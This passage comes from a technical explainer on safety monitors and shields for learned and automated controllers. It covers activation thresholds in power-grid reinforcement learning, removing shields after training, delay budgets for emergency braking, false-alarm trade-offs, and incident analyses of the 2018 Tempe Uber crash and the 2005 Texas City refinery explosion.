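The USB figures for SEVI are averages over only three three-hour training sessions per method. When the experimenters added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI's critic flagged only 57% of the USB runs that went wrong, compared with 51% for the ordinary critic. SEVI has no separate release condition, so the task policy regains control as soon as its proposal passes both tests. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that control can switch back and forth repeatedly early in training. They trained the recovery policy entirely on human-operated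 demonstrations, because a robot practising recoveries by trial and error would be experimenting where damage is most likely.

### Power grids: when may the agent act?

In power-grid control, the constraint applies *below* the threshold. Let $\rho_{max}$ be the load on the most heavily loaded line, as a fraction of that line's limit. The rule is

$$\rho_{max} \le \rho_{act} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do nothing}.$$

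The agent may act when the monitored quantity exceeds the activation threshold $\rho_{act}$. It mainly changes how lines, generators and consumers connect inside a substation, which redirects power at almost no cost. Grid operators want few such changes, because interfering with a healthy grid can make it less stable.

van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed agents built for this problem, mostly for competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. An entry from that year introduced the threshold, and it improved training considerably because the agent no longer had to learn what to do while the grid was safe. Later designers chose values from 0.6 to 1.0, with an average of about 0.93. Some also added a rule that returns the substations to their standard layout once the load has fallen below a second threshold,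 typically 0.8 to 0.95. One of them set a minimum time between these returns, which works like a dwell time.

The threshold changes the mathematics of learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent makes a decision at every step. Here a decision may be followed by two quiet steps or by two hundred, depending on the state of the grid and on what the agent did. A process with decisions of varying length is called *semi-Markov*. If the next decision comes after $\tau$ steps, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

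$$Q(s,a) = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the state at the next decision. Suppose the grid earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An action that keeps the grid quiet for 100 steps earns 63.4 before the next decision, and one that keeps it quiet for 2 steps earns 1.99. A program that credited each decision with a single step's reward would score both actions at 1. For this reason van der Sar and colleagues had to modify the standard learning program that they used.

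They then tested how the threshold affects performance on a simulated grid with 14 substations. Each step represents five minutes, and a full episode lasts about four weeks. A line that stays above its limit for more than two steps disconnects automatically. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn until the grid fails. The researchers trained five agents at each of four thresholds and ran every agent at all four. The table gives the share of episodes that the agents completed.

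| Threshold in operation | Trained at 0.8 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.0% | 10.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.95 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.99 | 60.6% | 75.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

When training and operation used the same threshold, completion rose from 13.0% at a threshold of 0.8 to 92.6% at 0.99. Much of this gain did not require retraining, since agents trained at 0.8 reached 60.6% when they ran at 0.99. Training at a slightly lower threshold than the operating one gives the agent more decisions to learn from in each episode. Doing so hardly lowered completion at 0.95 but lowered it a lot at 0.8.

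Agents with the opposite mismatch, trained at a threshold of 0.99 and run at 0.8, performed very poorly. They had learned only from grids with a line close to its limit, but at 0.8 they also had to act on much healthier grids. They completed 2.4% of episodes and survived 17.8% of the steps on average, compared with 20.9% with no agent.

The experiment tested only thresholds below 1.0, the point at which a line becomes overloaded, so it doesn't show that later activation is safer in general. Even an overloaded line has some minutes before it disconnects. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, an equivalent test would compare thresholds of 40, 20, 15 and 11 m. All of them leave room to stop, so the test would show the drawbacks of unnecessary braking but not the danger of braking too late. Van der Sar and colleagues expect performance to fall at thresholds above 1.0, because lines may break before the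 agent acts, but they didn't test this.

The results also depend on how good the agent's actions are. A lower threshold gives an imperfect agent more opportunities to make things worse. A simpler program, which simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest maximum load, completed every episode at a threshold of 0.95. The learned agents completed 78.6% at that threshold, so acting at 0.95 was not too early in itself. (The simpler program needed about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the learned agents.)

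When the researchers added an adversary that cut power lines, no agent completed a single episode at any threshold. Among agents trained against the adversary, those with the highest threshold survived longest, but they lasted only 7.0% of the steps, compared with 1.7% for agents trained and operated at a threshold of 0.8. Even the best of these agents kept the grid running for only about two days, so the results are weak evidence for any choice of threshold.

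### Removing the shield after training

A designer may want to remove a shield once the agent has learned its task, because the shield is too cautious or needs a computer that won't be on board. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) mentions this option for an agent that has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping the shield as a monitor if the policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

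Training with a shield is risky because the agent never encounters the consequences of blocked actions. If the shield removes weak braking from the available actions whenever the vehicle is within 15 m, nothing in training lowers the agent's preference for weak braking there. That preference can affect the vehicle's braking once the shield is removed.

Carr and colleagues tested this by training agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then removing it while training continued to 5,000 episodes. They removed it either all at once or gradually, by slowly lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across their six grid worlds.

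| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After sudden removal, the agents committed many violations and were still committing them when training ended. They still did better than agents that had never had a shield, so they had learned something about safety from shielded training. Gradual removal worked far better because the shield still blocked most unsafe actions but occasionally let one through, which earned a penalty. This led to 27 violations during training, which matter little in a grid world but could be unacceptable for a physical vehicle, so a vehicle would have to go through this stage in simulation.

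In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained policies with a shield that predicts whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. Without the shield, the policy was still unsafe, even though its training in a learned simulator gave no reward after an unsafe step. The policy therefore needed its shield, but the shield may not have made it unsafe, since agents trained without one often remain unsafe too. Testing whether the shield was the cause would take a comparison like that of Carr and colleagues, and recent examples seem to be rare.

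In one of the ten tasks, a simulated hopping robot never fell and earned 1,000 points, the full reward for staying upright. However, the shield intervened at every step, so the whole score came from the backup controller and the learned policy never controlled the robot. A designer can detect this by counting interventions, but not by looking only at reward and violations.

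## Late activation: how delay uses up the safety margin

The earlier calculation of the 10.5 m threshold assumes that the brakes take hold the moment the gap crosses it. On a real vehicle there is a delay, during which the vehicle keeps approaching the obstacle. If the vehicle leaves the recoverable set during this delay, the activation is late, however good the brakes are.

### Where the time goes

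| Source of delay | How it arises | Worst case for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The monitor reads the sensor at intervals, and the gap may cross the threshold just after a reading | 0.10 s |
| Filtering | Averaging several readings to suppress noise makes the result lag behind the latest one | none (raw readings) |
| Estimation | A program works out a quantity that no sensor measures directly from a series of past readings | none (direct measurement) |
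| Computing | The monitor evaluates the trigger condition and selects a response | 0.05 s |
| Communication | Readings travel to the computer and commands travel to the actuators | negligible |
| Actuation | Brake pressure takes time to build up | 0.15 s |
| Total | | 0.30 s |

Estimating the state adds a delay that is easy to overlook. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies monitors for mobile networks that must work out the network's state even if an attacker falsifies some measurements. An estimator that reads a window of $L$ samples recovers the state as it was $L-1$ samples before the latest one. If the vehicle's monitor needed five readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, its estimate would be 0.4 seconds old before any computing started.

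Learned controllers also add delays. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, points out that running a policy on a remote computer adds the time needed to send observations out and commands back. Some policies output actions in chunks, so the robot doesn't have to wait for each action to be computed, but it reacts later to changes in the scene. A monitor that checks the trigger condition only between chunks has the same delay, so it should run separately from the policy and check more often.

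### A delay budget for the vehicle

The worst thing the vehicle can do during the 0.3 seconds is speed up. If its software may be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the gap crosses the threshold, it covers $10 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.3^2 = 3.09$ m before the brakes take hold. By then it is travelling at 10.6 m/s and needs $10.6^2/(2 \times 5) = 11.24$ m to stop. With 0.5 m for sensor error, the threshold has to be about 14.8 m. In general, for a total delay $T$, a possible acceleration $a$ and a sensor error $e$, it is

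$$D = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} + e.$$

Suppose the designer ignores the delay and keeps the threshold at 10.5 m. If the sensor overstates the gap by 0.5 m, the true gap is 10 m when the reading crosses the threshold. The vehicle travels 3.09 m before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s.

| Speed | Threshold without delay | Threshold with 0.3 s of delay |
|---|---|---|
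| 5 m/s | 3.0 m | 5.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 10.5 m | 14.8 m |
| 14 m/s | 20.1 m | 26.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 40.5 m | 49.0 m |

The original 15 m rule is therefore about right at 10 m/s. Delay, acceleration and sensor error can use up all but 17 cm of its apparent 5 m margin. Around this point, every extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds about 1.5 m to the required threshold, so just over 0.01 seconds more would use up the remaining 17 cm.

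The budget also helps identify which improvements are worthwhile. Reading the sensor every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.1 would lower the threshold to 14.1 m. Forbidding the software to accelerate when an obstacle is within 20 m would lower it to 13.5 m and require no new hardware.

### The general rule

Al-Eryani states the requirement for any system of this kind: the worst movement possible during the total delay must stay inside the recoverable set. Let $\text{Reach}_T(x)$ contain every state the system could enter within a time $T$ of being in state $x$, whatever the primary controller and the surroundings do. The monitor may leave the primary controller in charge only while

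$$\text{Reach}_T(x) \subseteq R,$$

where $R$ is the recoverable set and $T$ covers everything from the crossing to the moment the response takes effect.

Jäger and colleagues note that switching rules derived from barrier certificates commonly predict only one control period ahead. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, such a rule commands a coasting vehicle to brake at a gap of 10 to 11 m. If computation and the build-up of brake pressure take another 0.2 seconds, braking starts at 8 to 9 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.2 to 4.5 m/s. Jäger and colleagues lengthened the prediction for their own delivery robot partly to compensate for actuator delay.

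### Why the average delay is no use

On average, the gap crosses the threshold halfway between two readings, so the average sampling delay is 0.05 seconds and the average total delay is 0.25 seconds. A designer who used that average total would set the threshold at 14.1 m. The vehicle would then hit the obstacle at up to 2.7 m/s if the gap crossed the threshold just after a reading.

Rare long delays do more damage but barely change the average delay. Suppose the monitor normally needs 0.05 seconds to compute but takes 0.45 seconds once in every 100 activations. The average computation time rises only to 0.054 seconds, but the total delay in the slow case is 0.7 seconds, which would require a threshold of 21 m. With a threshold of 14.8 m, one activation in 100 could end in a collision at up to 7.8 m/s.

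Ordinary tests can miss the safety effects of delay. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), outdated measurements and late actuation can lead to constraint violations even when normal performance is acceptable. A vehicle with a slow computer may track its lane well but brake too late.

Learned safety filters often run close to their time limits. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports computing times for a robot-arm filter that has 50 milliseconds for each decision. Its faster mode, which switches straight to a learned safe controller, averaged about 43 milliseconds over 100 steps, so some steps may have taken longer than 50. A slower mode, which looks for a safe action close to the proposed one, needed more than four times the available time. The delay didn't affect the robot's results because the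 simulator waits for the filter to finish, but a physical arm would have kept moving.

The longest delay in a test is a better guide than the average, but *Physical AI* warns that it may not be an upper bound. A program may stall under conditions the test never produced, such as when it requests more memory or waits for another program to release a shared resource. The survey recommends keeping such operations out of the time-critical path.

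The monitor also has to share each control period with everything else. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, writes the limit as

$$T_{\text{assurance}} \le T_{\text{control}} - T_{\text{decision}} - T_{\text{enforcement}}.$$

In a vehicle with a control period of 100 milliseconds, if the driving software takes 70 milliseconds to choose an action and passing on the command takes 10, the monitor has 20 left. Meeting this limit lets the system keep up with the control period, but the threshold must still allow for the delay between the monitored quantity crossing it and the vehicle responding.

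If nobody can prove a bound on the computing time, the designer can impose one. A timer that applies the brakes whenever the monitor has produced no result within 0.05 seconds limits the delay to 0.05 seconds, but causes some unnecessary braking. The black-box architecture of Mehmood and colleagues similarly switches to its stored safe plan after a timeout. The timer has to be simple and independent of the program it is timing, or it may stall too.

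The designer should publish the latency figure with the safety claim. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, lists maximum latency among the things developers must report, along with the safe set and the set of states in which the system can stop.

### Shields for delayed observations

A braking formula covers one obstacle in a straight line. For more complicated situations, *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds the delay into the shield. It starts from the same kind of *safety game* that Alshiekh and colleagues used, in which the environment and the agent take turns. Solving the game means finding every action after which the environment cannot force a violation. An ordinary shield permits exactly these actions.

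With a delay of $\delta$ steps, the shield has access only to the state from $\delta$ steps ago and the actions the agent has chosen since then. Relative to that state, the shield is deciding on an action $\delta$ steps in advance, and it cannot change the actions already chosen for the steps in between. Its decision rule therefore has to take those pending actions into account as well as the last observed state.

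If the vehicle's motion is exactly predictable and the obstacle cannot move, delay does no harm, because the shield can calculate the present gap from an old reading. The harm comes from not knowing how the surroundings have changed since that reading. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that a pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian last seen 3 m from the vehicle's lane may already be in it. The delayed shield therefore has to make the vehicle brake, where a shield with current information might let it coast past.

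An action has to be safe in every state the system might be in now. A longer delay leaves more possible states, so fewer actions are permitted. There may be none left, even if each possible state has a safe action of its own. For example, if a cyclist may have moved to either side of the lane, steering left and steering right are each safe in only one of the two cases. The shield therefore has to slow the vehicle before the uncertainty gets that large.

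Solving the delayed game directly takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the delay. The algorithm instead starts with no delay and adds one step at a time. If the agent cannot survive from a state with a one-step delay, it cannot survive from that state with a two-step delay either, so the algorithm discards the state before adding the second step.

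Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a replacement when the shield blocks an action. The first favours states with high *controllability*, the longest delay under which the agent could still stay safe. The second favours states with high *robustness*, the smallest number of steps to an unsafe state. A vehicle stopped 1 m from a wall with its brakes on has low robustness, because it could hit the wall within a step or two, but high controllability, because it can tolerate any delay if it stays where it is. In the experiments, the two choices usually led to the same action, and robustness is easier to compute.

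The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with its standard driving program modified to be more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights, and the shield controlled only one of them. Its model of the junction had more than a million states and was designed to underestimate the car's braking power. The other scenario had pedestrians near a crossing. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and stayed active for longer. They also switched on and off several times in one approach, because they repeatedly responded to the possibility of bad behaviour by the other car, which didn't happen.

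The cars avoided collisions in every junction scenario tested, and the pedestrian rule was never broken. However, the pedestrian shield sometimes reached states with no permitted action, where its guarantee no longer held. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute these states to rounding positions and speeds to whole steps. The tests didn't include a shield that ignored the delay, so they don't show how many collisions the extra caution prevented.

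The downside of delay is clearer in a second experiment, where a robot collected treasures in a grid world while avoiding a child who chased it. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each for shields that favour robustness.

| Delay | None | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Shield interventions | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

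With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures, and the first step accounted for more than half of that loss. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. That is acceptable for work done before the vehicle sets off, but half-second steps describe a delay like the vehicle's 0.3 seconds only coarsely. Finer steps would mean a larger $\delta$ and a much longer calculation.

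*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) examines how controllability and robustness are related. It gives a game in which a state can tolerate an arbitrarily long delay even though it is only a fixed number of steps from danger.

### Safety certificates with an expiry time

A barrier certificate expresses the vehicle's safety margin as a distance, but the computer's delays are measured in time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) converts the distance into a time limit for controllers that must keep computing new plans. Suppose a new plan takes 20 milliseconds to compute and check, but the current plan's certificate is valid for only another 19. A program that checks only whether the certificate is valid now would not speed up, and the new plan would arrive after the certificate expired.

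Let $h$ be the value of the certificate, $h_{min}$ the value at which it expires, and $\alpha(h)$ the fastest rate at which $h$ can fall. The certificate then remains valid for at least

$$\Phi = \int_{h_{min}}^{h} \frac{ds}{\alpha(s)}$$

seconds. For the vehicle coasting at 10 m/s, $h$ is the spare distance $d - 10$, and it falls at 10 m/s. At a gap of 15 m, the certificate has 0.5 seconds left. The engineers work out the formula in advance, so the running program only has to insert the current measurements.

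The monitor requests a new plan when $\Phi \le L + 2\Delta t$, where $L$ is the longest time a new plan can take and $\Delta t$ is the time between checks. One $\Delta t$ allows for a crossing just after a check, and the other reserves some time for the fallback. If no acceptable plan has arrived by the time $\Phi \le \Delta t$, the monitor switches permanently to the fallback. With $L = 0.15$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, the vehicle would request a new plan at 13.5 m and switch to braking at 11 m.

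Malik proves that the system stays safe indefinitely, assuming that the computing delay has a known upper bound, the switch to the fallback is instantaneous, and the fallback can keep the system safe forever from every state in which the monitor might activate it.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A check may find the coasting vehicle just over 10 m from the obstacle, with almost no time left on the certificate. If the brakes then need 0.15 seconds to build up pressure, the vehicle starts braking at about 8.5 m and hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s. The designer has to make the certificate expire farther from the obstacle to allow for this delay. Malik's own benchmark adds 0.72 m for a reaction time of 0.18 seconds at a closing speed of 4 m/s.

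The benchmark simulates one car following another, with five combinations of computing delay and checking interval. Two triggers that used only the distance between the cars broke the safety limit in all five. Malik's trigger never broke it, and neither did a method that simulates the cars' motion at every check, but the simulation took 121 microseconds per check on a small processor, compared with 2 for Malik's formula. Replanning at fixed intervals was also safe, but it produced hundreds of unnecessary plans in most settings.

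These results are better evidence that the formula is fast than that it is safe. In three of the five settings, Malik's trigger never requested a new plan or called the fallback, so something other than the trigger kept the car safe in those runs.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the following timeline, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

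| Seconds before impact | What the driving system recorded or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
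| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its own lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The system sees a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and starts to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the system then took 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in danger. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and had to start predicting her path again. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Almost all of this time counts as estimation delay in the delay budget, and the design set no upper limit on it.

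By the time the system recognised the emergency, its braking limits meant it could no longer stop in time. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Under those limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 m. To stop short of the pedestrian, the vehicle would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, one second before it recognised the emergency.

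By design, the system suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required more braking than these limits allowed. During that second, it checked the hazard, looked for another path or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators that it did this because it was concerned about false alarms, which could have made the vehicle perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system would only slow the vehicle gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

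For the vehicle in the running example, a one-second check of this kind would raise the delay to 1.3 seconds and the threshold from 14.8 m to 31.1 m. Checking for a false alarm is reasonable if the trigger is early enough to leave time for the check, but Uber's system started its check when no time was left.

The plan also relied on the operator to respond within the second, although the system gave no alert when suppression began. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken 3 seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging. Before the crash, the operator looked down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by a phone, failed to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre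 could be technically reasonable, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

A comparison with the car's original equipment shows how much the last second mattered. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system detected the emergency. In 17 variations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports its results.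 In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a crash dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The system now braked hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe, and it could build up braking four times as fast. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which is encouraging, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about whether false alarms would have been manageable at 45 mph.

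### Warnings that come too late for the driver

If the response is a warning, the total delay also includes the driver's reaction time. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake would raise the total delay from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds and the threshold to about 40 m.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating warnings of this kind in Tesla's FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. FSD is supposed to warn the driver when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras. In March 2026, the regulator upgraded its investigation. NHTSA (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Further crashes in Tesla's records included some in which an alert left the driver too little time to react. In each of these, the system had also lost track of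 a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA's memo lists nine crashes, up from four when the investigation began in 2024, according to Transport Topics (2026). The agency believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla has developed an update to the detection function. The company thinks the update might have affected three of the incidents, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA's descriptions combine late alerts with missing ones, so it isn't possible to say how many of the nine crashes involved late activation.

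## Missed and false activation

A wider margin makes up for a slow response, but it can't help if the response never starts. A more sensitive trigger can reduce missed activations, but it also causes more activations when nothing is wrong. The right balance depends on how often real danger occurs, and most safety functions guard against very rare events.

### Why a response never starts

The fault behind a missed activation can lie anywhere between the sensor and the brakes.

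| Cause | Example in the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Failed sensor | The radar has died, and the monitor keeps using its last reading of 40 m |
| Biased estimate | A bent bracket makes every gap read 20 m too long, so the reading never falls below 15 m |
| Wrong variable | The monitor measures the gap to other vehicles and ignores a fallen tree |
| Threshold out of reach | The rule also requires a speed above 12 m/s, and the vehicle is travelling at 10 |
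| Disabled function | A technician switched automatic braking off for a test and forgot to switch it on again |
| Dormant fault in the response | The monitor commands the brakes, but a valve has seized |

The first three causes lie in the measurement, and a trigger is only as trustworthy as its measurement channel.

It is hard to detect that a monitor tracks the wrong variable by inspecting the monitor, because it works as its designer specified. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor for a neural network in driving scenarios. The monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures, in which the network was wrong but reported no error. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than a fault in the monitor. The developers therefore know what to fix, but the monitor did not protect the vehicle in either case.

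### Faults that nobody notices

A driver notices failed steering at the next bend, but if the valve that lets the monitor apply the brakes seizes, the vehicle drives normally until an obstacle appears. Months without a violation are therefore no evidence that the valve works, since the rule may never have required the monitor to brake.

Process plants have the same problem with emergency shutdown valves, which can stand open for years and must then close within seconds. Engineers call a failure of the shutdown function *safe* if it triggers a shutdown, which everybody notices, and *dangerous* if it prevents one. Automatic diagnostics reveal some dangerous failures, such as a broken wire, but the others stay hidden until a real emergency or a *proof test*, in which technicians operate the function on purpose.

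Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and technicians test the function every $T$ hours and repair whatever they find. At a time $t$ after a test, the probability that the function has failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ as long as it is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to $\lambda T$ just before the next. The average over the interval is the *average probability of failure on demand*, where a demand is an event that calls for the response:

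$$\text{PFD}_{avg} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With $2 \times 10^{-6}$ hidden failures per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that the constraint fails when needed is 0.0088. With a test every five years, it is 0.044. If an emergency occurs once every ten years, the plant will be unprotected in one about every 1,140 years with yearly tests, and about every 230 years with five-yearly tests.

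International standards divide rarely used safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SIL).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The same valve is therefore in the SIL 2 range with yearly tests and in the SIL 1 range with five-yearly tests. These classifications use the average probability of failure. Just before a yearly test, the probability is higher, at 0.0175, which is outside the SIL 2 range.

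Closing a shutdown valve completely stops the plant, so operators prefer to test it rarely. A *partial stroke test* moves the valve only part of the way, which shows that it hasn't seized but not that it would close tightly. If the partial test reveals a share $C$ of the hidden failures, the average becomes

$$\text{PFD}_{avg} \approx (1-C)\frac{\lambda T_{full}}{2} + C\,\frac{\lambda T_{part}}{2}.$$

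With $C = 0.7$, monthly partial tests and a full test every three years, the result is 0.0084, slightly better than with a full test every year. With only the full test every three years, it would be 0.026. However, a partial test sometimes closes the valve completely by accident and shuts down the plant. Many operators have installed the equipment but don't use it because of this risk.

A road vehicle can test itself far more often. If it applied its brakes through the monitor's own command path at the start of every ten-hour shift, the same failure rate would give an average probability of failure of 0.00001. This figure would hold only if the test covered the whole function. Braking in the depot shows that the valve moves but doesn't show whether the radar can detect a pedestrian, and the probability of a failure that the test can't reveal keeps rising for the life of the vehicle.

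### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's final report (2007) describes instruments that failed in several ways at once.

Operators were restarting a unit with a distillation tower 170 feet tall. The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, up to about 9 feet. During the night, an alarm on the transmitter sounded at 72% of its range, but the operators kept filling the tower. They often exceeded the specified level during start-ups because they feared that too little liquid would damage the furnace. A separate high-level switch should have sounded a second alarm at 78% but did not.

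In the morning, liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours while almost none left it. Shortly after 1 p.m. the tower held about 158 feet of liquid, but the transmitter showed 7.9 feet, and its reading had been falling. The transmitter worked by buoyancy, so once liquid covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its level, and the density fell as the liquid warmed. Its calibration also came from an outdated data sheet. The tower then overflowed into its outlet pipe, and the relief valves released the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. Liquid erupted from the stack, and the vapour ignited.

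The silent switch had a dormant fault, and the transmitter gave a biased estimate whose error grew with the danger. A proof test might have found the faulty switch. Technicians had begun to check the alarms before the restart, but a supervisor told them there was no time. The start-up paperwork still recorded the checks as complete.

A second transmitter of the same type and range would not have helped much, because liquid would have covered it too. Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have revealed the problem within minutes, but the control room's display did not show the two flows together. The tower also had no automatic shutdown for a high level, so protection depended on people, who believed the transmitter's reading because it was plausible.

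### When real danger is rare

Suppose the vehicle's monitor checks its sensor 10 times a second and only one reading in a million falsely shows an obstacle. In 10,000 hours of driving, the monitor takes 360 million readings, so the vehicle brakes unnecessarily about 360 times. If it also brakes for one real emergency in that time, only about one activation in 361 is genuine.

The error rate per reading is therefore a poor guide to how the vehicle behaves. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the probability that the monitor raises at least one alarm during a sequence that is safe throughout. For the vehicle, this probability is about 3.5% over an hour of driving and 30% over a ten-hour shift. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) likewise counts the share of whole runs with an alarm.

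*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a learned barrier certificate still fits a system while it is running. The paper gives a proven limit on the probability of a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when the certificate is valid. On two systems with certificates known to be valid, the share of runs with an alarm stayed below the chosen limit. The paper adds that a low alarm rate doesn't prove that a certificate is valid, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety.

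Ordinary test programmes are too short to establish the rates that a vehicle needs. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With 95% confidence, its true false-alarm rate is therefore at most 3.6% per scenario, or about one in 28. For false activations to be as rare as real ones, the vehicle would need no more than about one false reading in 360 million. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a false reading.

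Engineers can instead set the threshold by fitting a curve to the largest recorded errors and extrapolating to rarer ones. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, warn that a threshold chosen this way is a fitted operating point and does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. The curve may fit badly, or conditions may change after the engineers fit it.

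### Trading one error for the other

Most detection programs output a confidence level, and the designer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 misses 1% of real obstacles and causes 360 needless stops in 10,000 hours, while a threshold of 0.9 misses 5% and causes 36. As in the earlier example, a collision counts as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The last two columns give the expected harm over 10,000 hours, measured in needless stops.

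| Confidence required | Real obstacles missed | Needless stops | Harm with 1 real obstacle | Harm with 100 real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 360 | 370 | 1,360 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 36 | 86 | 5,036 |

The stricter threshold is better on a quiet private road and much worse in a busy town, although the sensor and the harm of each error are the same in both. A designer who moves a system to a new environment should therefore recalculate the threshold, even if the detection program performs identically there.

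The calculation leaves out drivers who switch the function off after too many needless stops, as well as the danger of the activation itself. Startup and shutdown are among the most hazardous phases for a process plant, and a needless trip causes both.

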